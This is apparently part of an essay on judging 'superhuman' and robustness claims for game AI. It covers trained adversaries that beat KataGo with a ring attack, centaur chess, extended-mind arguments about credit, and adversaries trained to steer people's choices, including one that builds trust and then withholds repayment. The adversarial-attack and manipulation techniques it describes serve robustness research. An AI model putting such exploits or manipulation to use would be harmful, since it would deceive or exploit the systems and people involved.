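No program can outperform a copy of itself, and this limits its training-compute robustness. Suppose π plays an exact copy, and let b be the probability that whoever has Black wins. The copy wins with probability b when it has Black and 1 − b when it has White. If the two take each colour equally often, the copy's expected score is

½b + ½(1 − b) = ½.

A draw counts as half a win for each side, so draws don't change the result.

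Anyone who repeats π's training can make an equally strong opponent, so R(½) is at most the compute used to train π. For an attacker with white-box access, R(½) is zero, because they already have the weights and need no training. This is true of every program, even a perfect one. KataGo's weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware already has an equally strong opponent for it.

A capability claim therefore cannot require a system to beat every tool-assisted opponent. A useful test has to require the attacker to win well over half the games, to use much less compute than the system's own training did, or preferably both. The original ring attacker met both conditions. The ninth attacker won 42% of its games when its victim used 65,536 visits, which is less than the roughly 50% a copy of the victim would win, although the attacker took about a quarter as much compute to train and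 searched far less.

The attack on the transformer doesn't qualify as a low-compute attack. Someone starting from nothing could have trained a copy of the transformer with about a fifth of the compute used to train the attacker, and the copy would have won half its games against the original. For someone who already had the original attacker, the additional training took 73% as much compute as training the transformer. The result is still good evidence about the cause of the flaw, which doesn't depend on how much compute the attack took.

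When KataGo loses to a copy of itself, the loss does not count against its human robustness, because an ordinary player who took over from it would usually have done no better.

### Go programs since 2024

The May 2024 network appears to be the newest that anyone has tested publicly against a newly trained attacker. Tseng and colleagues ran that test in mid-2024, when KataGo had just begun to release larger and stronger networks. They left those networks out because supporting them would have taken extra engineering work. KataGo has since also released a transformer network, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. The record so far suggests that a new attacker could beat these networks too, but the resources it would need are unknown.

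More recently, a human has beaten KataGo in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it with a head start of two stones. now 財經's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he lost the first game, then took the match by winning the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and the others had already beaten it with rings. In *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 천 (2026) writes that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, a narrower claim that fits the record better.

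The conditions favoured Shin. He had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed in Lantz's *Go Lives* (2026), estimates that the head start was worth about 18 points and says KataGo played with its more aggressive handicap settings turned down. The match is therefore no evidence that the best human can beat KataGo on equal terms.

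Shin had help preparing, though he didn't use a ring attack. In the second game he chose the Flying Dagger, a long and notoriously difficult opening. Morse says he had memorised the correct moves from KataGo. One of the professionals who played the transformer had beaten it with the same opening. Shin's preparation helped him protect a two-stone lead, whereas Pelrine's had let him beat a customised KataGo after giving it nine stones.

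## Human and engine teams in chess

Pelrine and Shin had help preparing and then played alone. Some chess contests have allowed help during games since 1998. Chess players call a chess-playing program an engine, and a person who chooses moves with one a centaur. A centaur is an obvious tool-assisted comparator for an engine because both do the same task, often in the same tournaments. How hard a test this is for the engine depends on what the person adds, which has changed a great deal as engines have improved.

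### Kasparov and Topalov at León

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played six games in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster. Each player had a computer running chess software and an hour per game. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, attributes the closer result to the computers, which cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

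Hartston (1998), in a newspaper column from that week called *Chess*, gives the same score of two wins each and two draws, and adds that Kasparov won a five-minute play-off. Polhill (1998), in another column called *Chess*, counts the play-off and so reports a Kasparov victory. Polhill thought the match futile and liked only the play-off, in which neither man had time to use his computer. But they began it by repeating the first 21 moves of game one, which they had played with computers, so any live help the software had given with those moves now served as preparation.

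Ten games are too few to confirm Kasparov's explanation, but it is plausible. If it is right, giving two people the same tool narrows the gap between them, so it matters less which people a tester picks for comparison.

### Arno Nickel against Hydra

Hydra was a chess computer built with special-purpose chips and based in Abu Dhabi. Between September 2004 and March 2005 it lost two correspondence games to Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster from Berlin. A newer version drew a third game later in 2005, and Chessgames.com's profile *Arno Nickel* gives the match score as 2.5–0.5 in Nickel's favor. The rules let Nickel use engines and databases throughout. According to *Nickel - Hydra*, his notes on one of the wins, the players had 20 days for the game and two more per move.

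In June 2005 Hydra played six games against Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, who played without a computer. Hydra won 5½–½. By the Elo formula, that score puts Hydra about 417 points above Adams, while Nickel's score puts him about 280 points above Hydra. Nickel's rating in over-the-board chess, played without help, has never been higher than 2128, the level of a good club player and far below Adams's. The two gaps can't be added, because the conditions differed and Nickel's wins came against the older version. Still, a club player with engines and plenty of time did much better against Hydra than one of the world's best players did alone.

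In *Adams can beat Hydra!*, Lutzenberger interviewed Nickel before the Adams match. Nickel said that Hydra was weak in quiet positions, which require a long-term plan more than calculation, and that extra thinking time had not helped. If Hydra misjudged such a position, he said, searching deeper would not correct the error. In the game he annotated, Nickel got a knight to the centre of the board, where Hydra could not drive it away. Hydra's next moves looked logical but put no pressure on him, and it resigned after his 43rd move.

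KataGo also kept misjudging some ring positions however long it searched. But the ring attacker played like a beginner, while Nickel and his engines had to play strong chess throughout. Nickel wrongly expected Adams to have a good chance of drawing the match 3–3 or beating Hydra. A published interview had in effect revealed Hydra's weakness to Adams, but an unaided player could not survive its tactics long enough to exploit it.

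### The freestyle tournaments

In 2005 the website Playchess hosted the first PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament, which admitted any combination of people and computers. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated in the main section. One played without human intervention and scored 3½ out of 8. The other had human help and scored 4, so adding a person to a strong machine did not guarantee success. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that a grandmaster with a less powerful machine outclassed the last engine left playing alone.

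A team called ZackS won the tournament. Many spectators suspected that a strong grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, was behind it. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the players as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three ordinary computers. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5–1.5, although he had computers of his own and the help of a colleague rated above 2600.

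The two amateurs described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three candidate moves or fewer, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each man then analysed different moves, and they compared the engines' evaluations of any promising line. They knew which kinds of position each engine evaluated poorly. In the third game of the final, they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first in favour of one that forced Dobrov's queen to a worse square.

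They had also prepared thoroughly. Stephen had tested ideas in that game's opening in hundreds of games on the Playchess server and had found an important 16th move in a correspondence game. The pair were still following their preparation at that point and had more time on their clock than at the start.

Kasparov says that a weak human with a machine and a better process beat both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The result fits his summary, but one knockout tournament is weak evidence for a general rule. ZackS admit that they probably had a losing position in one game of an earlier match, which they recovered to win.

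Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared results from conventional, centaur (human-engine team) and engine tournaments. They found that the abilities that win centaur games are unrelated, or even negatively related, to traditional chess skill. Engines replaced the old skill, and skill at working with engines became a new source of difference between players. Because the data are tournament records and not an experiment, the players chose which events to enter, and strong players who took up centaur chess may differ from those who did not. Even so, the finding makes it hard to choose comparators, because a tester cannot get the best human-engine team just by giving the best chess player an engine.

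Engines playing alone soon did better. In June 2007, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). A team led by the programmer Vasik Rajlich, which included his wife Iweta, an international master, won the final, and Mission Control came sixth, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

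### An engine comes first

By the 2017 Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, the order had changed. An engine entered as Zor came first, and the best centaur, who played as Thomas A. Anderson, came third. The margin was tiny. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a discussion among the players, Ozymandias notes that another entrant, Soloman, had tied for first, and Anderson writes that only the tie-break left him third.

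Ozymandias, who also competed, analysed the games during the event. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Ozymandias discarded forfeits and disconnections and corrected some results that mouse slips had decided. After about 20 games each, Zor had 11.5 points and Anderson had 11. About 89% of games were draws.

So many draws limit what a tournament can reveal. Suppose a player never loses and wins every game that isn't drawn. With 89% draws, the player's average score is

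0.89 × ½ + 0.11 = 0.555,

which corresponds to a rating gap of only 38 points. Chance also matters more than half a point. If two players are equally strong and 89% of games are draws, a score over 20 games has a standard deviation of about 0.74 points. The 2017 result therefore doesn't show that the best engine was better than the best centaur. It shows that they were too close for the tournament to separate, which is already a large change from 2005.

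Some entrants played part of the tournament as centaurs and part as engines, presumably with the same equipment, so their results in the two roles can be roughly compared. Nine players in Ozymandias's table had at least four games in each role. Four had a higher performance rating as centaurs and five as engines. Paul, for example, was 64 points better as a centaur, and Newton296 was 85 points worse. The samples are small, players chose when to switch, and Ozymandias warned that the recorded roles were not always right. Still, if people had been adding a lot, the table should show some sign of it.

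Players disagreed about what a person still contributed. One centaur, Jef Kaan, said he compared several engines' evaluations at critical moments and chose an aggressive engine move when it matched his hunch that an attack would work. Ozymandias agreed that centaurs played better than engines but called the difference negligible, and thought the choice was now more about style than strength. Thomas Zipproth, who maintained a large opening book (a store of moves that an engine can play without calculating), wrote in the same discussion that most wins came from errors in such books or from weak opponents.

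People also introduced their own errors. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists freestyle games whose results changed because somebody slipped with the mouse or entered the wrong move. In one, White was a pawn up in a position Black should have held, and White won because of a slip that had nothing to do with chess judgement. Engine bugs decided games too, but a person who has to enter every move adds a way to lose that a directly connected engine doesn't have.

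### Correspondence chess

The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, so its top events are now long contests between people with powerful computers and days to think. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with a score of plus twelve, meaning twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with plus two. Edwards (2023) writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of his wins came from a clerical error, and that strong correspondence events now regularly end without a single win.

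Edwards describes how people used to beat well-equipped opponents. In one game, the engines of the time preferred a line that won a pawn. Edwards saw that it led to a dead draw because the defender could set up a blockade. He found another move that led to a winning ending too far ahead for the engines to see. In a 2017 game, he played a new 12th move that he had thought of beforehand and that a computer had confirmed worked. Both people and machines had overlooked the move because at low search depth it appeared to lose a piece.

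In his example from the world final, which began in 2020, Edwards aimed for a fixed pawn structure against Sergey Osipov and worked out a four-step plan to lure one of Osipov's pawns down the board. He needed 37 moves to make the pawn advance one step. He believed he could force the next step too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

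Edwards thinks this kind of slow manoeuvring may be the main hope people have left. He may well have understood the position better than the engines did, but the plan did not win the game, which is the most recent one he offers as evidence.

### The value of one or two moves

All these teams could consult an engine whenever they liked. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured what happens when live help is limited to a few moves. Both players were copies of the engine Stockfish set to a rating of 1500, roughly that of a person past the beginner stage. A third copy, set to 3190, which is stronger than any human, followed the game and could choose a fixed number of White's moves. Each average comes from a million games.

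The best method for timing the help compares two estimates. One is how much White's expected final score would rise if the helper chose this move and the two weak players then finished the game. The other is how much it would rise if the helper waited for the best later opportunity. Write U for the first estimate and V for the second. The helper steps in when

U ≥ V + θ,

where θ is a margin that Keren set by trial. A model trained on 100,000 earlier games supplies V. With two moves to give, the helper also takes into account what the second will be worth after the first.

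The last column converts White's average score into a rating gap over Black with the Elo formula.

| Help for White | Average score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | 10 |
| One move, randomly timed | 0.512 | 8 |
| Five moves, randomly timed | 0.585 | 60 |
| One move, well timed | 0.705 | 151 |
| Two moves, well timed | 0.822 | 266 |

White's first-move advantage accounts for the 10 points in the top row. One well-timed move therefore adds about 140 points, and two add about 255. A single move at a random moment adds nothing, even though the helper is nearly 1,700 points stronger than the player. Most moves in a game either don't matter much or are ones a weak player would find anyway, so the helper has to choose the right moment as well as the right move. A simpler rule, under which the helper intervenes as soon as the gain passes a fixed threshold, scored 0.656 with one move.

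The players in the experiment were engines. Keren compared them with people of about the same rating on the website Lichess and found that people are worse at turning an advantage into a win. When White had an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the engines averaged 0.81 and the people 0.64. Keren subtracts an average difference of 0.08 from the engine result and estimates that one well-timed move would give a person a score of about 0.63, equivalent to a rating gap of about 92 points. Nobody has yet run the experiment on people.

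These figures apply to games between equally weak players. Against a much stronger opponent, a 1500 player with two good moves would still lose because of the rest of their moves. The experiment matters more for the human side of a capability claim. If a test is meant to measure unaided people, a little undetected help at the right moments would make them look much stronger than they are. If a test allows limited help, a limit on the number of assisted moves is not very informative unless the tester also specifies who decides when the help comes.

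### The collapse objection

Using human and engine teams as the comparator is a problem when the engine far outplays people. Suppose the person follows the engine's advice except for a few moves chosen independently. The team's result is then the engine's own result, plus or minus whatever those moves gain or lose. When the engine is much stronger, most independent moves will lose something, so the person does best to make very few of them. The team becomes an engine with somebody entering its moves, and beating the team shows only that a system is better than the engine.

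The verdict also depends on which engine the person could get. Hydra did not outperform the best centaurs of 2005, but an engine from 2017 would presumably have beaten them easily, because their software was much weaker. If the person may use the system under test, the copy bound means the system can't be expected to score more than half against that person. We would learn little about human ability from any of these results, and "superhuman" is supposed to be a claim about people.

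*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports a stronger version of the objection from the writer Gwern, that no useful combination of person and machine lasts more than about ten years because "humans soon will be only a liability". One commenter replied that chess has few options and no hidden information, so it may be a poor guide to other work. That reply fairly limits the general claim, but it doesn't show that centaurs remain useful in chess.

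Defenders of centaurs answer that a person doesn't need to calculate better than an engine to be useful. An engine examines only a tiny part of the possible continuations, so a person can direct its search, as ZackS did, or pursue a plan whose benefits lie beyond its search, as Nickel did. Edwards did both. A person who is much weaker overall could therefore still improve the team if they know when to interfere. Keren's randomly timed moves suggest that this condition is demanding, since even a far better player's move was worthless without good timing.

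The reply was clearly right in 2005, when human-engine teams were knocking out the strongest machines. It was still defensible in 2017, when players who had tried both ways of competing thought a person added a little. The later evidence is much weaker. Edwards wrote in 2023 that neural-network engines had changed everything within about two years, and he could offer only a hope, supported by a drawn game. Engines have not become worse since then, so the collapse objection is probably correct for chess as it is now played, at least for a typical person with a top engine.

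The evidence supports only "probably," because nearly all the recent games are draws. If good play from the starting position leads to a draw, a team could understand chess better than its opponent and still only draw. Zipproth suggested starting games from sharper openings, such as the King's Gambit, with each side taking White in turn. Such a test could give both sides the same engine and hardware and add a person to only one. Any difference in the scores would then be due to the person, whose contribution none of the tournaments measured separately.

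The objection is also weaker when the person is an adversary. Nickel's wins exposed a weakness in Hydra, its handling of quiet positions, and would have done so whether he or his engines had found the decisive moves. Someone who wants to know how a system can fail has no reason to discount a failure that was found mostly by software.

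## Who wins when a person uses a machine's help

Kellin Pelrine beat a customised KataGo in 14 games out of 15, using a method that another program had found. In 2023, people on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, argued over whether he or the program that found the method deserved the credit. They were commenting on a post by the user Taran, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which based the claim in its title on wins like Pelrine's.

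One commenter called the framing misleading because a training algorithm much like KataGo's own had used a lot of computing power to find a winning strategy, which people then carried out. The commenter imagined a chess player who could query a simulator of the champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times, and thought that a person who prepares with a strong enough engine is no longer the one playing.

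Taran replied that this was ordinary preparation. Anybody about to play Carlsen would study his games with a computer, and if it found a refutation of an opening he liked, they would play it. If they won, Taran would not credit the win to the computer, or to a friend who found the winning line, or to an opening book that Carlsen hadn't read. In Taran's view, players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and the match score doesn't record where they learned them.

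The commenter also objected that the ring attack hardly worked against other Go programs, but withdrew the objection after one of the researchers explained how significant even a few wins against those programs were. Taran instead answered that a refutation of one chess opening doesn't work against other openings either.

The comparison with chess preparation is good but not exact. Human opponents prepare too, and they change their play after losing. Another participant expected that Carlsen, if he kept playing the opening, would have a reply to the refutation ready. The KataGo networks that Pelrine faced stayed fixed, so a single discovery could win game after game. That made his preparation unusually valuable, but it doesn't shift any credit from him to the program that helped him.

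### A general idea or a script

Both sides accepted that a person can get so much help that the win stops being theirs. The commenter thought this depended on how powerful the engine was, while Taran thought it depended on what the engine provided.

Nobody can memorise every winning line of a game, so a tool that helps only with preparation has to supply something abstract that the player can apply to many positions. Taran argued that if a human trainer supplied the same thing, we would call it an insight, a tactic or a strategy.

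Taran made an exception for discoveries so simple that they take no skill to use. If a computer found that two silly opening moves would give Carlsen a stroke and make him play at random, somebody who played those moves could not really claim to have beaten him, however hard the moves had been to find.

This suggests asking whether the tool gave the player a general idea to apply or just a script to repeat. In the same discussion, one of the researchers contrasted the ring attack with Go exploits that repeat specific sequences, for example by finding a game that a program lost and replaying the key parts of it. Replaying moves this way takes an accurate memory and very little understanding of Go.

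The ring attack is closer to a general idea than to a memorised sequence of moves. Taran's recipe gives the order of the steps but doesn't specify where any stone goes. Pelrine also used the method against programs that the attacking program had rarely beaten, which he could hardly have done by repeating memorised moves.

Under the recipe, a player who counts the liberties and seems certain to lose the race should go ahead anyway, because the program will often play elsewhere. This would be bad advice against a person, so Pelrine learned more about Go programs than about Go. Players have always used this kind of knowledge about their opponents, such as that a particular one defends badly when short of time.

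Many cases fall between an idea and a script. Shin Jin-seo's memorised moves in the Flying Dagger were close to a script, but he still had to play the rest of the game. An attack could also contain neither. Taran imagined one in which every move looks reasonable and the program somehow loses, without any strategy that a person could identify. A person could probably carry out such an attack only with live help.

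The test can show whether the player contributed something, but not how to divide the credit. Strong players who don't know the ring attack lose to KataGo almost every time, and so would most of Taran's readers, who know the attack but lack the skill. Suppose both win rates are zero, and a player with both the skill and the idea wins 93% of games, as Pelrine did. Then adding the idea to the skill raises the win rate by 93 percentage points, and so does adding the skill to the idea. The two contributions sum to 186 points, twice the total gain, so the results can't determine how much of the win was Pelrine's.

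Pelrine got the idea from a program that loses even to the Go novice in *Human games*, so he was not relying on a better player's skill either.

### Otto and his notebook

Both sides of this dispute assumed that the player and the tool are separate. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers rejected that assumption for some tools and argued that a person's mind can include things outside the body.

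Clark and Chalmers's first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If an implant in the player's head did the same rotation, we would count it as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the head.

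They turn this into a general rule, the parity principle, under which a part of the world is part of the cognitive process if it does something we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head. They also write that actions like pressing the Tetris button demand a "spread of epistemic credit".

Their second example is about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers.

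The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim about processing from the claim about beliefs, and finds the second more contentious. In games, a player's written notes on an attack resemble Otto's notebook, while an engine that works out moves during play is more like the Tetris button.

Not every useful object becomes part of a mind. Clark, in *Memento’s Revenge*, a later reply to critics, gives three rough conditions:

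- The resource is reliably available, and the person typically uses it.
- The person more or less automatically trusts what it supplies.
- The person can get at the information easily when they need it.

Otto's notebook meets all three conditions. A book in a home library doesn't, and neither does Google on a phone, which fails the condition about trust. Other people qualify only in rare cases. The 1998 paper had a fourth condition, that the person consciously accepted the information in the past, but Clark and Chalmers doubted it was necessary. They also allowed that some intermediate cases may have no definite answer, or one that depends on why somebody is asking.

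### Objections and replies

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that the theory confuses being coupled to a mind with being part of one. A gardener's movements depend constantly on the spade, but we don't conclude that the spade is part of the gardener. Likewise, Otto's dependence on his notebook doesn't by itself make the notebook part of his mind.

Clark agrees that a notebook on its own isn't a cognitive system, but points out that a single neuron isn't one either. His claim is about the notebook's role in a larger system. This answers the objection that his theory implies that notebooks have thoughts, but it doesn't settle which connected things belong to the larger system. For that, Clark relies on his three conditions, which a critic can reject.

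Adams and Aizawa also argue that notebooks and brains are too different to belong to one science. Biological memory follows regularities, such as the tendency to recall the first and last items of a list best, and they doubt that any such laws cover notepads, photo albums and palmtop computers. They add that ink marks, unlike thoughts, have meaning only by convention. Clark replies that a person can reason by imagining overlapping circles that stand for sets, and that those circles also get their meaning by convention. He answers the doubt about laws by suggesting that processes inside the brain may differ from each other as much as they differ from a notebook. The point about imagined circles is convincing. Whether a science of extended minds is possible remains open, as Clark accepts.

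Robert Rupert, another critic, holds that minds depend heavily on tools that remain outside them. On this view, Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and he forms a belief about the street when he looks. Clark and Chalmers think the belief about the notebook complicates the explanation needlessly. We don't explain Inga's walk by a belief that her memory contains the address, and Otto uses his notebook as habitually as Inga uses her memory. Their reply works well for habitual use, but less well for a chess player who wonders whether to trust an engine's evaluation, because we need the player's beliefs about the engine to explain the move.

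Kim Sterelny gives a further reason to treat tools as outside the mind. Notebooks and screens are in a shared space where other people can interfere with them, so users need to guard against deception in a way they don't with their own memories. Clark responds that people often fail to check what they see. In experiments on "change blindness", viewers miss large changes to a film scene while attending to something else.

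Sterelny's worry applies in practice to anyone who plays with an engine's help. A player who automatically accepted KataGo's evaluations during a game would meet Clark's condition about trust, but would also lose to the ring attack. Making the tool more fully part of the player can therefore give the player the tool's weaknesses.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) later applied the theory to language models in *ChatGPT, extended*. They connected a model to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications and named the result Digital Andy. When a user asks a question, a separate app finds relevant passages and sends them to the model along with the question. The three researchers asked whether the store was to the model what the notebook is to Otto, and concluded that it was not.

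They discuss two problems. The first is redundancy. When they asked "Who is Otto?", the model without the store wrote about the Germanic origins of the name, while Digital Andy identified the man with the notebook. But the model could also identify him without the store once they told it to impersonate Clark, so the information was already inside it. The second problem is agency. Otto decides to open his notebook, but the app, not the model, starts every search of the store.

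The agency problem also applies to Keren's chess experiment, in which a strong engine chose when to take over a move from a weak player. The player never asked for help, so the engine looks much more like a second agent than like part of the player. If the player had chosen when to consult the engine, the case for treating the two as a single extended player would have been stronger.

### Three players

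The conditions give different results for a player who has memorised the ring attack, one who consults an engine at every move, and one who owns an engine but rarely uses it.

The first player, such as Pelrine, already has the idea in memory when the game starts, so even philosophers who reject extended minds would count it as the player's knowledge. The program that found the idea isn't part of the player, because it does nothing during the game. Clark and Chalmers require an outside resource to play an active role "in the here-and-now", and they distinguish this from causes at the far end of a long chain of events. On their account, one ordinary person plays against KataGo, which supports Taran's side of the dispute.

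The player who consults an engine at every move is the disputed case. The engine is always available, the player always uses it, and its suggestions are easy to read. The parity principle also applies, since choosing a move is plainly something we would call thinking if it happened in the head. A correspondence player who has worked with engines for years has a better claim that the engine is part of their mind than somebody who borrows one for an afternoon, since Clark and Chalmers give much less weight to one-off use. *New Scientist* describes Clark's concern that people who extend their minds with generative AI and other online services become vulnerable if the services fail. A power cut, the magazine's example, would end such a player's engine help at once, but a temporary failure doesn't disqualify the engine, just as sleep doesn't disqualify Inga's memory.

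Clark's trust condition is the difficult one. The two amateurs of team ZackS checked their engines' advice and sometimes overruled it. This scrutiny was probably one of the reasons they won, but under Clark's condition it makes the engines less clearly part of them. A person who enters every engine move without question meets the condition perfectly but contributes nothing. The teams in which the human matters most are therefore hard to treat as single extended agents.

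Nyholm (2023) distinguishes AI that extends a person's mind from AI that lets them behave in artificially intelligent ways. Someone who just enters an engine's moves behaves like a brilliant chess player, and we can explain this without supposing that the engine has extended their mind. Ashe Vazquez Nunez, who writes about Go and AI, counts personal notes and flashcards as part of an extended mind but sees a meaningful difference between these and Go programs. Clark seems more open to counting AI as part of the mind. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, he says he expects people to get used to extending their minds with personalised AI.

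The third player owns an engine, as anyone with a phone easily can, but owning it is not enough to make it part of the player. Clark and Chalmers make the same point about a Filofax, a pocket organiser. If its owner often acts without consulting it, or answers "I don't know" before checking it, its contents count less clearly among the owner's beliefs.

However, a tool can decide a game without being part of the player. If the third player consults the engine only once, at the right moment, the engine fails the condition about regular use, but its effect on the result could still be large, as it was in Keren's experiment. Whether a tool counts as part of the player's mind is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects the score.

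### What depends on the answer

A tester can often avoid the question by specifying whether the person may use an engine. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that an engine can be part of a chess player, a tournament can still ban engines, and it could ban a chess implant for the same reason. Clark and Chalmers also accept that the brain, perhaps with the body, is a proper object of study as the set of resources a person can always bring to a task. So "better than any person without an engine" is a meaningful claim whether or not their theory is right. But if it is right, a tester can't assume that "any person" already excludes the engine.

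The capability claim depends more than the robustness claim on whether the person or the machine gets credit for a win. Before testers can check whether a system outperforms every member of a group of people, they have to decide whether a person with an engine counts as one member of the group. They also have to decide whether a person who has learned a computer's discovery counts as the same person with more knowledge or as someone using the computer's skill.

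For a robustness claim, the attacker can be a person, a program, or any combination of the two. Calling a person and a program "one extended agent" instead of "a person with a tool" doesn't change how often the system fails or how much electricity the attack used.

Whether Pelrine's 14 wins refute the claim that KataGo is superhuman depends on who gets credit for them. If all the credit goes to the attacking program, no person outperformed KataGo in those games, and they don't refute the claim. If the credit goes to Pelrine, a person did outperform it, and the claim has to be limited to people who don't know the attack. Either way, KataGo kept losing to an opponent without a computer, so it can't be called robust against people who have studied the attack.

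So credit matters for a capability claim, because it compares a system with particular people and is supposed to tell us something about what they can do. Credit hardly matters for a robustness claim, because a company whose system fails has the same problem whoever deserves credit for the attack.

This division is difficult to apply in games, where losing and failing are hard to separate. If a stranger on a Go server beats KataGo, we need to know whether the stranger outplayed it or exploited a blind spot, and finding out looks very much like deciding what deserves credit for the win.

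But the question here is why KataGo lost, and we can answer that without knowing whose win it was. A tester using Tseng and colleagues' definition of human robustness, for example, would judge a ring game the same way whether Pelrine, the attacking program or the two together set the trap, and could do so from the positions on the board.

Deciding what counts toward the attacker's compute budget is harder. Pelrine's attack used 2,223 GPU-days if we count the search, and almost none if we don't. His wins therefore refute a claim that KataGo is robust against anyone with less than 1,000 GPU-days only if we leave the search out. Counting the search treats it as part of his effort, which raises a question much like the earlier one about credit.

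Testers can answer most of this objection by reporting the resources needed to find an attack separately from those needed to repeat it, which don't depend on who did the original work. The objection still partly holds when a threat model covers only "unaided" attackers, because somebody has to decide whether a memorised discovery counts as aid.

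## Human beings tested by a trained adversary

The program that learned to beat KataGo played about a million practice games against it. No human champion has ever faced an opponent who prepared like that. At ten games a day, a champion would need 274 years to play a million games, and their play would change greatly over that time.

One objection to using trained adversaries as a standard is that it is unfair. Calling a system "superhuman" compares it with people, and a fair comparison would give both the same test. Nobody knows whether people would pass a test against a trained adversary. If they would fail too, a system's failure does not show that it is worse than they are.

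### A simulator of Magnus Carlsen

The simulator of Magnus Carlsen that the LessWrong commenter imagined in the argument over credit also bears on fairness. If someone trained an attacker against a copy of Carlsen that never tired and never learned, as Wang and colleagues trained one against KataGo, the attacker would very probably find a way to beat it. Few people would then conclude that Carlsen had never been the world's best chess player.

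Taran accepted that such an attacker would find flaws in Carlsen and win consistently, but expected that only a top grandmaster could exploit those flaws, if a person could understand them at all. KataGo, by contrast, loses to a program that amateurs can beat.

On this view, a system should be judged by how much skill it takes to beat it. That standard is reasonable, but Taran's claim about Carlsen is a prediction that nobody has tested on a champion. The closest experiments used ordinary people and much simpler tasks.

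### Steering people through three tasks

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a rough equivalent of the Carlsen simulator. Training an adversary directly on people would have taken far too many trials, so they recorded people doing a task and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice. They then froze this network and trained an adversary to control its choices. Finally, they used the adversary on new people recruited through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk.

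In the first task, people chose 100 times between two squares. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would earn a reward if chosen. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so neither was better overall, and it tried to make people prefer one of them, the target. Somebody with no preference would pick the target 50% of the time, but the 157 people in the test picked it 70% of the time. The adversary had learned to place the other square's rewards at moments when the person was unlikely to choose it, so people didn't see most of them.

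The second task tested self-control. People saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind but hold back for a rare kind, which made up 10% of the shapes. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and had no information about how each person was responding. It put more of the rare shapes late in the session, when people make more mistakes. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. That is 23% more errors, but only about two more in 350 trials.

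The third was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest any amount with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to repay. One version of the adversary (played by 209 people) was trained to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first to win trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another version (played by 155 people) was trained to leave both sides with equal earnings. The first version earned significantly more than either the fair version or a partner that repaid at random, and the fair version produced the smallest gap in earnings.

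These results show that a machine can learn to steer strangers by using a model of people in general. They are much weaker evidence about experts, because the participants had no reason to suspect an opponent and the adversary controlled the rewards or the order of events, which no chess player can do.

A trained adversary may not have been necessary. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the three researchers' entry in a competition that used the same two-square task and 3,521 people. They wrote a rule by hand, guessing that regular patterns attract people. The target square gave a reward on every second click at first, and later on every third, fourth or fifth. If a person tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they came back. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost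 exactly the same rate as with Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary.

The competition's organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), instead concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that mathematical models of choice were the most successful approach. Part of the disagreement may be because the hand-written rule reacted to each choice, while some entries fixed every reward in advance.

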